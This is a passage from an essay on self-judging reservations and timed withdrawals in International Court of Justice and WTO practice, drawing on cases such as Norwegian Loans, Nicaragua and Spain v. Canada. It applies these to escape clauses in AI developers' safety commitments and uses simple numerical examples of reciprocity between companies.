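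James Crawford, an Australian lawyer who later joined the Court, replied to Lauterpacht in 1979 in *The Legal Effect of Automatic Reservations to the Jurisdiction of the International Court*. "Automatic reservation" was Lauterpacht's term for a self-judging reservation. One can also defend such reservations by appealing to consent. States need not accept the Court's jurisdiction at all, and they may consent case by case. A state with a self-judging reservation has agreed in advance to some cases and kept the right to refuse others when they arise. Since it could have refused them all, it is hard to see how the reservation wrongs anyone.

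How states and judges have treated the rest of Article 36 also favours the defenders. Malgosia Fitzmaurice (1999) recounts that the limits in Article 36(3) are no longer enforced. Strictly applied, they would invalidate practically every reservation except time limits and conditions of reciprocity. If the Court can overlook paragraph 3 so that more states will join, perhaps it can overlook paragraph 6 as well.

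The parallel is imperfect, though, because overlooking paragraph 6 lets the defendant set the limits of the Court's jurisdiction after the case has begun. Overlooking paragraph 3 narrows that jurisdiction, but the Court can still determine its limits.

Lauterpacht had considerable support from other judges on this premise. Bazanth, in *An Unresolved Question* (2022), finds similar views in the opinions of Judge Guerrero in Norwegian Loans, three judges in the Interhandel case of 1959, and three more in a fisheries dispute between Spain and Canada in 1998. But the premise rests on a specific provision of the Court's Statute, so it applies to AI developers only where a law or an agreement gives someone else the power to interpret their policies. Where no one else has that power, the objection to developers' self-judging clauses has to be that the clauses leave no obligation.

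### Whether the clause can be removed

A judge who finds one term of a contract invalid can often remove it and enforce the rest, if the term was not essential. The Court might have deleted only the words "as understood by the Government of the French Republic", leaving an ordinary exclusion of domestic matters that the Court could apply itself. Lauterpacht agreed that the Court should save a declaration when it can, but he thought these words were too important to remove. The US Senate had insisted on the same formula despite doubts about its legality. India and South Africa had cancelled their earlier declarations to add it to new ones. In France, a parliamentary rapporteur had said that the reservation safeguarded French rights "in all spheres and in all circumstances".

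India and South Africa provide good evidence because they replaced declarations that lacked the clause in order to add it. The Senate's record is weaker evidence because its Foreign Relations Committee had unanimously preferred a declaration without the clause, and the 51 votes for Connally's amendment do not show how many senators would have rejected the resolution without it.

Other judges disagreed more about this step than about Article 36(6). In Interhandel, another case on the Connally reservation, Judge Spender thought the offending words could not be separated from the American declaration, while Judges Klaestad and Armand-Ugon thought they could. According to Bazanth, the latter two considered that the United States had shown its intention to accept the Court's jurisdiction by taking part in the case. The European Court of Human Rights later took a similar approach to a different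 kind of restriction in Loizidou v. Turkey (1995), when it struck out the territorial limits Turkey had placed on its acceptance of the European system and held Turkey to the rest.

If a tribunal removes only the invalid exception, the drafter is left with a larger promise than it chose to make, which is a good reason not to write such an exception. If the tribunal voids the whole instrument, the drafter is free of the promise. A state whose instrument is voided loses the ability to sue others under the optional clause, but a developer whose safety commitment is voided loses only whatever credit the commitment had earned it.

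Lauterpacht accepted that his conclusion would apply well beyond France. By 1957, the United States, Mexico, Pakistan, India, South Africa and Liberia had similar clauses, and Britain had just excluded any question that in its own opinion affected its national security. He held to his conclusion when he dissented from the judgment of the International Court of Justice (1959) in Interhandel, writing that without a valid American declaration the Court could not even rule that Switzerland's claim was inadmissible.

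The Court has never adopted or rejected this argument. In Norwegian Loans, the majority declined to examine the validity of the French reservation because neither side had questioned it. Lauterpacht pointed out that neither side was ever likely to. The state that wrote the clause can hardly attack it, and its opponent wants to use it. Bazanth argues that the Court should raise the question on its own initiative, because judges have a duty to apply the law whether or not the parties mention it. But the Court decided Interhandel on another ground. In the 1998 fisheries case, Spain argued that a Canadian reservation was self-judging, but the Court interpreted it in "a natural and reasonable way" and dismissed the claim.

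### Good-faith review

A tribunal can review a party's use of a self-judging clause for good faith, letting the decision stand if the party acted honestly and had a plausible reason. It therefore does not have to choose between voiding the clause and accepting whatever a party says under it.

Lauterpacht had favoured this test himself in a 1953 report to the International Law Commission, a United Nations body that works to codify international law. By 1957 he had changed his mind. He now thought that a duty to act in good faith has legal meaning only if someone impartial can decide whether a state has met it, and the governments that made these reservations had refused the Court that power. He also expected the test to be unworkable. To find that a state's claim was so wrong as to be dishonest, the Court would have to examine the merits of a dispute that it might have no right to hear.

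Norway disagreed, even though it was relying on the clause. It accepted that a government using the reservation in a manifestly international case would be abusing its rights, and that the Court could then hear the case. The United States first argued, in a case against Bulgaria, that nobody could use the Connally reservation arbitrarily. In 1960 it reversed its position, dropped the case and told the Court that a determination was final "irrespective of the propriety or arbitrariness of the determination".

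How much good-faith review achieves depends on how much a party can plausibly claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state faces 100 possible cases, of which 10 are truly domestic, 60 are arguably domestic, and 30 are plainly not domestic. If the Court applies the exclusion itself, it excludes 10 cases. If the state's word is final, the state can exclude all 100. Under good-faith review, it can exclude 70. Lauterpacht believed that hardly any cases are plainly not domestic, which makes his scepticism easier to understand.

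In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice interpreted a 1956 treaty with an exception for measures "necessary to protect" a party's "essential security interests". The Court contrasted it with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which excepts any action that a party "considers necessary" for the same purpose. Because the 1956 treaty did not include the word "considers", the Court examined for itself whether the American measures were necessary, even though national security was at issue. It did not have to decide how far it would review a clause that did include the word.

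States that want to judge for themselves must say so explicitly, and many have done so. The United States began routinely including self-judging language in its investment agreements. Argentina's 1991 investment treaty with the United States lacked such language, but after its financial crisis of 2001 and 2002, Argentina argued that the treaty's security exception was self-judging anyway. The tribunals rejected this argument, and one added that it would have reviewed Argentina's good faith even if the clause had been self-judging.

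**Djibouti v. France (2008).** The clause in this case did include the word "considers". Under a convention on criminal investigations, either country could refuse a request for help if it considered that helping was likely to harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. Djibouti asked for the French file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French official who had been working at its justice ministry, and a French investigating judge refused. France claimed sole discretion to decide when the clause applied. Djibouti replied that this would make the convention meaningless, since either side could always refuse.

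The Court held that France had "very considerable discretion" but had to exercise it in good faith. It examined whether the reasons for the refusal were of a kind the convention allowed, and whether the proper authority had made the decision. It did not examine whether releasing the file would have harmed France. France passed this test, but the Court found that it had breached a separate article, which required a state to give reasons for refusing, because it had given Djibouti none.

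**Russia – Traffic in Transit (2019).** Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that Russia had restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods. Russia relied on the GATT exception, which it called "totally self-judging", and denied that the WTO's panel could review its use of the exception. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, agreed that the panel had nothing to judge.

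The panel instead divided the clause into parts. The exception covers action that a country considers necessary for its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances, including "war or other emergency in international relations". The panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency and whether Russia had acted during it. It let Russia define its own security interests, as long as it did so in good faith and explained them, and judge whether its measures were necessary, as long as their connection to those interests met a "minimum requirement of plausibility". Russia met every part of the test.

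Governments can fail this test, however. Saudi Arabia, which had cut ties with Qatar, relied on a clause with the same wording to justify not prosecuting a broadcaster that was pirating a Qatari company's programmes. In 2020 a WTO panel accepted that there was an emergency and that Saudi Arabia had a policy of avoiding contact with Qataris. But prosecuting the pirate would not have required such contact, so the panel found no plausible connection between the failure to prosecute and the emergency. Saudi Arabia appealed to the WTO's appellate body, which had stopped functioning, so the report never became binding.

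The Saudi case suggests that Lauterpacht was too pessimistic about good-faith review. The panel compared Saudi Arabia's actions with their stated purpose and found a mismatch without having to prove dishonesty. But its task was easier than that of a judge deciding whether something is "essentially" domestic, because the clause listed specific circumstances and the government had stated a specific policy.

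These cases do not decide whether the Court may review a reservation like Connally's, which limits the Court's jurisdiction itself. The clauses in these cases modified a duty to share a file or to let trade pass, and the tribunals' jurisdiction came from elsewhere. A release clause in an AI developer's policy is closer to the French and Russian examples, since it modifies a duty to maintain safeguards. But the developer would first have to give someone the authority to review the clause.

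Some states have tried to rule out even good-faith review. A 2006 trade agreement between the United States and Peru contains a self-judging security exception. Under a footnote to it, if a party invokes the exception in arbitration, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". Several of India's investment treaties make decisions to invoke such an exception non-justiciable, meaning that no tribunal may review them.

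### A scale of self-judgment

The table adapts these legal models to one promise by an AI developer: "We will not release this model without the agreed safeguards unless…" Each sample wording completes the sentence. The scale runs from fully self-judging to fully reviewable, assuming that the developer has agreed to some form of outside review.

| Step | Sample wording | What a reviewer could examine | Legal model |
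|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "…we invoke this exception, which any reviewer shall find to apply." | Only whether the developer invoked it | Footnote in the Peru–United States agreement |
| 2 | "…we consider that a rival has been careless." | Whether the developer was honest and had a plausible reason | Djibouti–France convention |
| 3 | "…we consider that a rival has been careless, and have published our evidence three months in advance." | The same, plus whether it gave notice and evidence | Withdrawal clause of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
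| 4 | "…a rival has released a comparable model without them, and we consider our release a necessary response." | Whether the rival did so, and whether the response is plausibly connected to it | GATT security exception |
| 5 | "…a rival's release has made them useless, a question on which reviewers will give weight to our assessment." | Everything, but with restraint | Emergency clause of the European Convention on Human Rights |
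| 6 | "…an independent reviewer finds that a rival's release has made them useless." | Everything | 1956 treaty in Nicaragua v. United States |

The Connally reservation is worded as a step 2 clause, but the United States came to claim that it had the effect of step 1. Anthropic's condition that it no longer believes it has a significant lead is also worded as step 2. OpenAI's adjustment clause combines objective conditions with the company's own assessment of the overall risk, which puts it near step 4. Neither company has agreed to let an outsider overrule its finding.

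Step 3 can be useful even without a reviewer. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give three months' notice and state those events. As Schill and Briese recount, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, and Russia, Britain and the United States publicly questioned whether its stated reasons were extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty. They did not need a court to do this, because the treaty had obliged North Korea to give its reasons.

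## How reciprocity lets one party use another's escape clause

A self-judging clause can also harm the state that wrote it. Because states accept the Court's jurisdiction reciprocally, a defendant may rely on the plaintiff's reservations as well as its own, even a reservation that lets the state invoking it decide whether it applies.

### The rule as a formula

Let D(A) be the set of disputes that state A's declaration accepts, and D(B) the set that state B's declaration accepts. The Court may hear a dispute between them only if it lies in both sets:

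J(A, B) = D(A) ∩ D(B)

The symbol ∩ means the intersection, which is what the two sets have in common. The International Court of Justice wrote in *Case of Certain Norwegian Loans (France v. Norway)* (1957) that two declarations confer jurisdiction "only to the extent to which the Declarations coincide in conferring it".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 disputes could arise between states A and B. A excludes the 20 that concern fishing. B excludes the 30 that began before 2000, 5 of which also concern fishing. The two reservations together remove 45 disputes (20 + 30 − 5). A accepted 80 and B accepted 70, but the Court may hear only the 55 that both accepted, whichever state sues.

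Suppose A has a self-judging reservation that excludes whatever A considers domestic, and A then sues B. The Court lets B use the reservation as if B had written it, so it now excludes whatever B considers domestic. Read literally, the reservation would not help B, because A has brought the dispute to an international court and plainly does not consider it domestic. With the substitution, if B's opinion is final, B can place all 100 disputes in the excluded set, which leaves the intersection empty. A can do the same when B sues.

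### Norwegian Loans

Between 1885 and 1909, the Norwegian government and two Norwegian state banks sold bonds abroad, many of them to French investors. France maintained that the bonds promised payment in gold, and Norway disputed this. When war broke out in August 1914, Norway suspended the right to exchange its banknotes for gold. It later restored the right twice and suspended it twice more, the last time in 1931. A Norwegian law of 1923 allowed a debtor who had promised to pay in gold to postpone payment if the creditor refused banknotes at their nominal gold value.

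The French bondholders refused the banknotes, and in 1925 their government took up their cause. Over the next thirty years, the two governments discussed sending the matter to a commission of experts, to arbitration or to the Court. Norway rejected all of these and said the bondholders should sue in Norwegian courts, which they never did. France applied to the Court on 6 July 1955.

Norway raised four objections:

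1. The dispute concerned Norwegian law, not international law. If any doubt remained about this, Norway would rely on France's own self-judging reservation for domestic matters.
2. France had accepted jurisdiction only over disputes about facts later than its declaration of 1949, and these facts were earlier.
3. The two banks were legally separate from the Norwegian state.
4. The bondholders had not tried the Norwegian courts.

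The second objection was an ordinary use of reciprocity and relied on a date that anyone could check, but Norway abandoned it during the case. Norway's own declaration contained only a ten-year term and the condition of reciprocity, so Norway had to rely on France's exception for domestic matters.

France replied that a 1907 convention both countries had signed made the payment of contract debts an international question, so Norway could not call this debt domestic. The Court answered that the convention only required states to try arbitration before using force to recover debts. The Court did not examine whether the dispute really was domestic. Norway, "equally with France", could exclude disputes that it understood to be domestic.

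On 6 July 1957, the Court held by 12 votes to 3 that it had no jurisdiction, so it never decided whether Norway owed the bondholders gold.

The judges in the majority disagreed about the reasoning. Lauterpacht voted with the majority because he thought the French declaration was void. Judge Moreno Quintana relied on Norway's other ground, that national law governs state loans. Vice-President Badawi thought the Court should have considered that ground before the reservation, according to *World Law*.

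One dissenter, Basdevant, agreed in *Opinion dissidente de M. Basdevant* that Norway could use the French reservation but thought the Court had given Norway more than it had asked for. Norway had mentioned the reservation only as a fallback, had argued at length that the dispute was domestic, and had accepted that a government must use such a reservation in good faith. Basdevant read this as inviting the Court to check Norway's reasons. He also pointed out that the General Act, a 1928 treaty, separately bound both countries to accept the Court's jurisdiction. The majority set this treaty aside because France had based its application on the two declarations alone. A plaintiff that can rely on a second commitment is therefore safer naming it at the start.

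France lost because of a clause that it had written itself and had not tried to use against Norway. It replaced the clause two years later.

### The American case against Bulgaria

On 27 July 1955, Bulgarian forces shot down an Israeli El Al airliner over Bulgaria, killing all 58 people on board, including nine Americans. Negotiations over compensation failed. The United States told Bulgaria that it could not accept conditions "making payment a matter of grace", and sued Bulgaria in October 1957.

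In September 1959, Bulgaria objected to the Court's jurisdiction, relying partly on the Connally reservation. The destruction of a foreign airliner hardly seems a domestic matter, even when it happens in a country's own airspace.

On 13 May 1960 the United States withdrew the case, along with its earlier argument that nobody could use the reservation arbitrarily. In its letter, printed in the International Court of Justice's *Correspondence*, the United States explained that it had told the Court in Interhandel, a case brought against it by Switzerland, that no tribunal could review a determination under the reservation. It conceded that, under the rule in Norwegian Loans, Bulgaria had "the same rights and powers" under the reservation as the United States. The Americans could not ask the Court to review Bulgaria's determination without letting it review their own in later cases. The Court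 removed the case from its list on 30 May, according to the International Court of Justice's *Aerial Incident of 27 July 1955 (United States of America v. Bulgaria)*, two days before hearings were due to begin.

However, the United States might well have lost even without the Connally reservation. Israel had also sued Bulgaria over the airliner, and the International Court of Justice dismissed its claim in *Case concerning the Aerial Incident of July 27th, 1955 (Israel v. Bulgaria)* (1959). The judges held that Bulgaria's 1921 acceptance of the old Permanent Court's jurisdiction had lapsed when that court was dissolved. The United States relied on the same acceptance, so by May 1960 its case was weak and it had less to lose by dropping it to protect the reservation.

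### What reciprocity does not cover

Interhandel was a Swiss company whose largest asset was its stake in General Aniline and Film, an American corporation. In 1942 the United States seized almost all of the corporation's shares, claiming that the German company I.G. Farben owned or controlled it. Switzerland maintained that Interhandel had cut its ties with I.G. Farben in 1940. In May 1948 Switzerland asked the United States to return the assets, and the United States gave its final refusal on 26 July. The Court held that the dispute arose on that date.

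The American declaration covered disputes arising after 26 August 1946, including this one. The Swiss declaration took effect on 28 July 1948, two days after the refusal, but it did not exclude earlier disputes. The United States argued that Switzerland, if sued, could have refused jurisdiction over disputes that arose before its declaration took effect, and that reciprocity gave the United States the same right.

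The International Court of Justice unanimously rejected this argument, according to the summary in its *Interhandel Case (Preliminary Objections)* (1959). The Court held that a state may rely on a restriction in its opponent's declaration, but "[t]here the effect of reciprocity ends." In terms of the formula, the dispute was in both sets, and the United States was asking the Court to shrink the Swiss set to what Switzerland might have accepted if it had been more cautious. Switzerland still lost, by nine votes to six, because Interhandel's lawsuit was pending in the American courts.

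The Court set another limit in its first judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The American declaration promised six months' notice before termination. On 6 April 1984, the United States announced that it was excluding disputes with Central American states, effective immediately, and Nicaragua sued three days later. Nicaragua's own declaration had no fixed term, and the United States argued that Nicaragua could end it without notice. On this argument, Nicaragua had not accepted "the same obligation" and so could not hold the United States to six months.

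The International Court of Justice (1984) disagreed. It held that reciprocity applies to the "scope and substance" of what states have promised, including their reservations, but not to the formal conditions for making or ending the promise. A state cannot use reciprocity to escape the terms of its own declaration. The Court also doubted that Nicaragua could have ended its declaration without notice, since good faith would require reasonable notice from Nicaragua too, and three days was not reasonable. In any case, the Court compares the two declarations as they stand on the day the plaintiff files, so it does not matter which state had been freer to change its declaration before then.

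Suppose one AI developer promises 90 days' notice before withdrawing from an agreement and another promises only 10. If they adopted the Court's rule, the first could use the second's escape clause but would still owe 90 days' notice. Neither could claim an exception that neither had written, even if the other would have been wise to include it.

### Three companies and one clause

Each AI developer currently has its own safety policy, and no reciprocity rule lets OpenAI invoke an exception in Anthropic's. If companies made promises to one another, they would have to decide whether each could use the others' exceptions.

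In a hypothetical example, companies A, B and C each make separate promises to the other two not to release a model above a certain threshold for a year. A's promises contain the words "unless, in A's opinion, the other company has been careless". B and C include no exceptions. All three agree that if one company includes an exception in its promise to another, the other may use that exception in return.

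| Pair | Who can escape on the strength of its own opinion |
|---|---|
| A and B | A, using its own clause, and B, borrowing A's |
| A and C | A, using its own clause, and C, borrowing A's |
| B and C | Neither |

One clause has weakened two of the three pairs. If *n* companies are bound this way, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. One company's clause weakens the *n* − 1 pairs that include that company, or 2/*n* of the total. Among sixteen companies, the number that signed the Seoul commitments, one clause would weaken 15 of the 120 pairs.

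The optional clause also works between pairs of states. In Nicaragua, the Court described the declarations as "a series of bilateral engagements". According to Fitzmaurice, Humphrey Waldock, a later president of the Court, saw "little mutuality among the collective body" of states that had made them. This limits the damage from self-judging reservations to pairs that include a state with one. In 2022 Bazanth found such reservations in the declarations of four states: Malawi, Mexico, the Philippines and Sudan. If those four still have them, and 74 states have declarations in force, the reservations weaken 286 of 2,701 pairs, or about 11 percent.

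Pairs would protect companies less well. A state can answer one neighbour's lawsuit and refuse to answer another's, but a company cannot release a model with respect to A while withholding it with respect to C. Suppose A decides that B has been careless and releases its own model. B may now use A's clause to disregard its promise to A, but it must still wait because of its promise to C. C is in the same position. B and C must therefore wait out the year while A takes the market, unless they agree to release each other from their promises.

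The companies could avoid this by making their promise binding only while all three comply. But then, if A judges that B has been careless and releases its own model, B and C no longer have to wait either. Anthropic's current matching commitment, which depends on all of its close competitors, has a similar weakness.

An all-or-nothing agreement also becomes more fragile as more companies include self-judging clauses. Suppose each company with such a clause has a 10 percent chance of using it in a given year, independently of the others. If only A has one, the agreement has a 90 percent chance of surviving the year. If all three companies have one, the chance falls to 73 percent (0.9³), and with sixteen, to 19 percent.

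### Whether the threat deters anyone

A self-judging reservation helps a state when it is sued but hurts it when it sues another state. If a state expects to be sued six times and to sue twice, and all eight cases matter equally, it should keep the reservation. If those numbers are reversed, it should drop the reservation. Reciprocity therefore mainly deters states from keeping such reservations if they want to take others to court.

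Reciprocity also gives a state a stronger reason to remove the clause than to refrain from using it. Opponents can invoke the clause as long as it remains in the state's declaration, even if the state has never invoked it, as happened to France. Restraint still has some value, because a state may be held to its own interpretation of the clause. The United States had told the Court in a case against Switzerland that its determinations under the clause were final, so it found it hard to deny Bulgaria the same power.

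Most states that had such clauses eventually removed or amended them. Britain, like France, replaced its own opinion with a test under international law. Bazanth describes the reservation as a "trap" for the state that makes it, and attributes its decline partly to this and partly to the forceful opinions of judges who thought it invalid. These causes are difficult to separate. France changed its declaration after losing to Norway, but Lauterpacht had attacked the clause's validity in the same case. There is also little case law to use as evidence. According to *World Law*, as of 1960 Norwegian Loans was the only case in which the Court's judgment had depended on a self-judging reservation.

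The American record suggests that the threat of reciprocity is a fairly weak deterrent. In June 1958, eleven months after France's defeat, the United States invoked the Connally reservation against Switzerland, declaring the sale of the seized shares a domestic matter. Its representative later called this objection "somewhat moot", and the Court did not rule on it. In 1960 the lawyer Louis Sohn warned that American investors' claims abroad were likely to "founder on a rock of our own making", since a host country could easily call its treatment of foreign investors domestic. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee nevertheless postponed the proposal to delete the self-judging words that March, six weeks before the United States dropped its case against Bulgaria. The reservation stayed in force until the United States withdrew its entire declaration after the Nicaragua case.

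The United States showed some restraint in using the reservation. The 1960 letter described a policy of not making arbitrary determinations, and in 1984 the United States told the Court that it had decided not to invoke the reservation against Nicaragua, while keeping the right to do so in other cases. Fear of reciprocity might explain this restraint. Another possible explanation is that the United States had other objections available and would have struggled to present military and paramilitary activities in another country as a domestic matter.

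Developers might feel the threat more strongly than states do, because a rival could respond within months. In the earlier example of two companies, each got 3 if both waited and 1 if both proceeded, while a company that proceeded alone got 4. Suppose A uses its clause at the start of the year and B invokes the same clause later. If A proceeds alone for a fraction *x* of the year, it gets 4*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 3*x*, which is more than 3 only if *x* is above two thirds. The threat therefore deters A if B can follow within eight months.

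A company that values proceeding alone at only 2 gets 1 + *x*, which never reaches 3, so it has no reason to use the clause if it trusts B to wait. But a company that values proceeding alone at 4 and is more than eight months ahead of its rival would gain by using the clause, even if it knew the rival would then use it too.

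## Reservations and withdrawals timed to avoid a particular case

A state that sees a dispute coming can avoid court without a self-judging clause, by adding a reservation to its declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction or by withdrawing the declaration. It has to act before the case is filed, but unlike a state that invokes a self-judging clause, it does not have to make a claim about the dispute that a tribunal might review for good faith.

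To avoid a particular case, a state has to add a reservation to its declaration, or withdraw the declaration, before the other state sues. Governments have also changed their declarations while a case was pending or after losing one, which was too late to affect that case but could prevent the next one.

### When a change takes effect

Dadra and Nagar-Aveli were two Portuguese enclaves surrounded by Indian territory. In the summer of 1954, pro-Indian forces overthrew Portugal's authority there, and India refused to let Portugal cross Indian territory to restore it. Portugal still claimed sovereignty over the enclaves and a right of passage to reach them. It accepted the Court's jurisdiction on 19 December 1955 and sued India three days later. Its declaration reserved the right to exclude "any given category or categories of disputes" at any time, effective as soon as it notified the UN Secretary-General.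 India argued that this condition made the whole declaration invalid.

The International Court of Justice upheld the condition in *Right of Passage over Indian Territory (Portugal v. India)* (1957). India feared that Portugal could use it to remove a pending case from the Court, but the judges read it as applying only to disputes that a state brought after the notification. They relied on the *Nottebohm* case of 1953, in which Guatemala's declaration had expired a few weeks after Liechtenstein sued. The Court had kept that case because an event after the filing could not take away jurisdiction it already had.

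India also complained that other states would never know from one day to the next what Portugal had accepted. The Court conceded some uncertainty, but thought it no greater than the uncertainty caused by states that could terminate their whole declaration without notice. India was one of those states, and on 7 January 1956, sixteen days after Portugal sued, it replaced its declaration with one containing new reservations. The new declaration came too late to affect Portugal's case, but it weakened India's objection.

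A state still usually gives up less by adding a reservation than by terminating its declaration. A state that terminates can no longer use its declaration to sue anyone, whereas Portugal could exclude one kind of dispute and go on suing over everything else. The Court replied that reciprocity would let Portugal's opponents rely on any new exclusion. That is true, but a state loses very little by excluding a kind of dispute in which it only ever expects to be the defendant.

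The Court also rejected India's complaint about speed. India received a copy of Portugal's declaration on 30 December, eight days after the suit, and the Secretary-General's official copy only on 19 January. India argued that with more time it could have relied on Portugal's condition to exclude the dispute. The Court answered that any state under the optional clause must be prepared for a new member to sue it on the day that member joins. Britain and several other states have since adopted reservations that exclude suits by states that joined less than twelve months earlier.

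### The American letter of April 1984

In early 1984, Nicaragua's government was fighting rebels whom the United States had armed and trained. On 6 April, three days before Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, US secretary of state George Shultz wrote to the UN Secretary-General to exclude disputes with Central American states from the court's jurisdiction for two years. He said the exclusion was meant to promote regional peace talks.

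The American declaration required six months' notice "to terminate" it, but Shultz wrote that his letter took effect immediately, "notwithstanding the terms" of the declaration. The United States appealed to reciprocity. It also argued that the notice period did not apply because it had modified its declaration without terminating it, and that every state has an inherent right to modify its declaration until another state sues. By 1984 several states had expressly reserved such a right, and the United States thought it unfair to deny it to a state with an older declaration.

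The International Court of Justice rejected these arguments in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1984). The judges thought it made no difference whether the letter was called a modification or a termination, since its purpose was "a partial and temporary termination". The United States could change its declaration, but it had promised other states "freely and by its own choice" that a change would take effect only after six months. The letter therefore could not take effect before 6 October, and Nicaragua had sued almost six months before that.

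The American distinction between modifying and terminating a declaration would have made the notice period nearly useless. A state could have immediately excluded every dispute it expected by calling the change a modification, while its declaration formally remained in force.

The International Court of Justice found by fifteen votes to one that it had jurisdiction, but only eleven of the sixteen judges accepted the optional clause as a basis for the case. The Court also found jurisdiction under a 1956 commercial treaty, which was the only basis Judge Oda accepted in *Separate Opinion of Judge Oda*. He argued that Nicaragua had never validly accepted the old Permanent Court's jurisdiction. Nicaragua made a declaration in 1929 and cabled the League of Nations in 1939 that its ratification was on the way, but the League never received the document.

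Pax (1985), in *Nicaragua v. United States in the International Court of Justice*, called the judgment an "unprecedented departure" from the Court's earlier insistence on consent. This is a serious criticism of the finding that Nicaragua could sue. If Oda was right, Nicaragua could not have used the optional clause even if Shultz had never sent his letter. The criticism seems much weaker against the ruling on notice, which held the United States to a term it had written.

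Together, the Portuguese and Nicaraguan cases give the following rules:

- If a declaration reserves the power to change it immediately, a change takes effect when the state notifies the Secretary-General.
- If a declaration contains a notice period, a change takes effect when that period ends.
- If a declaration has no fixed term and does not mention notice, good faith appears to require a reasonable period, and three days is too short.
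- A case that a plaintiff has validly begun continues, even if the defendant later changes or withdraws its declaration.

### New reservations

In April 1970 Canada prepared two bills on the marine environment. The United States opposed one of them, which claimed the power to control pollution from ships up to 100 nautical miles from Canada's Arctic coast. On 8 April, Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau told the House of Commons that Canada had submitted a new reservation "to guard against any possible litigation" over parts of the bills. *The New Canadian Declaration of Acceptance of the Compulsory Jurisdiction* (MacDonald, 1970) reports that opposition members asked why the government had not waited until the House had discussed the bills. Trudeau replied, in effect, that Canada had to file the reservation before the bills' first reading to avoid an American suit.

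The United States criticised Canada for keeping the matter from the Court. T. C. Douglas, leader of Canada's New Democratic Party, said the criticism came "with poor grace" from the country that had adopted the Connally amendment.

Canada dropped the reservation in 1985. By then, the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea contained a special power for coastal states to control pollution in ice-covered waters. The Arctic reservation is probably the best argument for allowing changes of this kind, because Canada was addressing a real problem that the law did not yet cover, and the law later changed in Canada's favor. But nobody could be sure in 1970 that it would, and a state with a much weaker claim could have filed the same reservation.

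Canada did something similar in 1994, after cod stocks off Newfoundland collapsed. On 10 May it introduced a bill to let its officers act against foreign vessels fishing in part of the northwest Atlantic beyond its 200-mile zone. The same day, it deposited a new declaration, identical to the previous one except that it excluded disputes "arising out of or concerning" such measures and their enforcement. The government called this "a temporary step in response to an emergency situation".

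On 9 March 1995, officers from a Canadian patrol boat boarded and seized the Estai, a Spanish fishing vessel, about 245 miles from the Canadian coast. Spain sued on 28 March, arguing that Canada had no right to board or seize a Spanish ship on the high seas.

In *Fisheries Jurisdiction (Spain v. Canada)* (1998), twelve of the International Court of Justice's seventeen judges agreed with Canada that its reservation covered the dispute. Spain had asked the court to resolve any ambiguity against the state that drafted the reservation, and to read "conservation and management measures" as meaning only measures that international law permits. The majority rejected both arguments. In their view, a reservation defines what a state has accepted, so there is no reason to read it narrowly, even if it replaces a declaration that accepted more.

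The judges gave weight to Canada's intent and found evidence of it in its news release, its ministers' statements and the debates in Parliament. Canada had been quite open about wanting to keep the Court from ruling on its new law, and this helped its case because it left little doubt about the reservation's purpose.

The judges also observed that states sometimes make reservations "precisely because they feel vulnerable about the legality of their position or policy". Under Spain's reading of the reservation, the Court would have had to decide whether the seizure was lawful, which was the question in dispute, before it knew whether it could hear the case. The reservation would then have protected Canada only if the seizure was lawful, in which case Canada would have won anyway.

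The judges added that a state remains responsible for violating other states' rights whether or not it accepts the Court's jurisdiction. Canada had kept the case out of the Court, but its duties towards Spanish ships had not changed. An AI developer that rewrites its safety policy goes further, because it changes the duty itself.

In March 2002, two months before East Timor became independent, Australia excluded disputes about maritime boundaries from its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction. Australia and East Timor disagreed about their boundary in the Timor Sea, which has large reserves of oil and gas. Australia also excluded suits by any state that had accepted the Court's jurisdiction less than twelve months earlier, so a new state could not sue immediately after accepting it. The Australian government argued that neighbours should settle boundaries by negotiation.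 East Timor later used the Convention on the Law of the Sea, which obliged Australia to take part in a conciliation. The conciliators could not impose a result, but the two countries signed a boundary treaty in 2018.

In March 2014, the International Court of Justice ruled for Australia in a case about Japan's whaling programme in the Antarctic. Japan ended that programme and designed another. In October 2015, it excluded disputes about the living resources of the sea from the Court's jurisdiction under the optional clause, and within two months its whaling fleet sailed for the Antarctic again. The reservation did not affect the 2014 judgment, but it prevented Australia from using the optional clause to challenge the new programme.

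In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued Britain at the International Court of Justice for failing to pursue nuclear disarmament. The judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote ended the case in October 2016 on the ground that the two countries had no legal dispute when the Marshall Islands sued. In February 2017 Britain excluded disputes about nuclear weapons from its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had also consented to jurisdiction and were parties to the same case. Any one of those four can prevent this condition from being met, just as a single secretive competitor can prevent Anthropic's matching commitment from applying.

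Britain's 2017 declaration also requires a state to give six months' written notice before suing it. Because Britain keeps the right to add reservations with immediate effect, it could use those six months to exclude the dispute it had been warned about. The notice requirement may have a legitimate purpose, since it gives the two governments time to negotiate. But together with the power to amend, it allows Britain to avoid any unwanted case under the optional clause, provided it adds a reservation before the six months end.

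Japan and Britain changed their declarations in response to cases that had already ended, and neither escaped an existing judgment. Canada and Australia acted before anyone had sued, and they prevented the Court from ever considering a dispute they foresaw. The rules on timing do not distinguish between these motives, and the result is the same for a state that wants to sue.

### Withdrawals

Iran and France each withdrew its declaration after another state sued it. Britain sued Iran in May 1951 over the nationalisation of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. In early July, the Court ordered both sides not to make matters worse while the case was pending, and Iran withdrew its declaration within days. The Court dismissed the case in 1952 for a reason unrelated to the withdrawal. Iran's declaration covered only disputes about treaties that it had accepted after ratifying the declaration, and the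 judges found that Britain could not rely on any such treaty.

Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice in May 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to take part, and in January 1974 it withdrew its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction. The Court continued with the cases anyway. It ended them that December without ruling on the tests, because French leaders had publicly promised to stop testing in the atmosphere and the judges held that these promises were binding.

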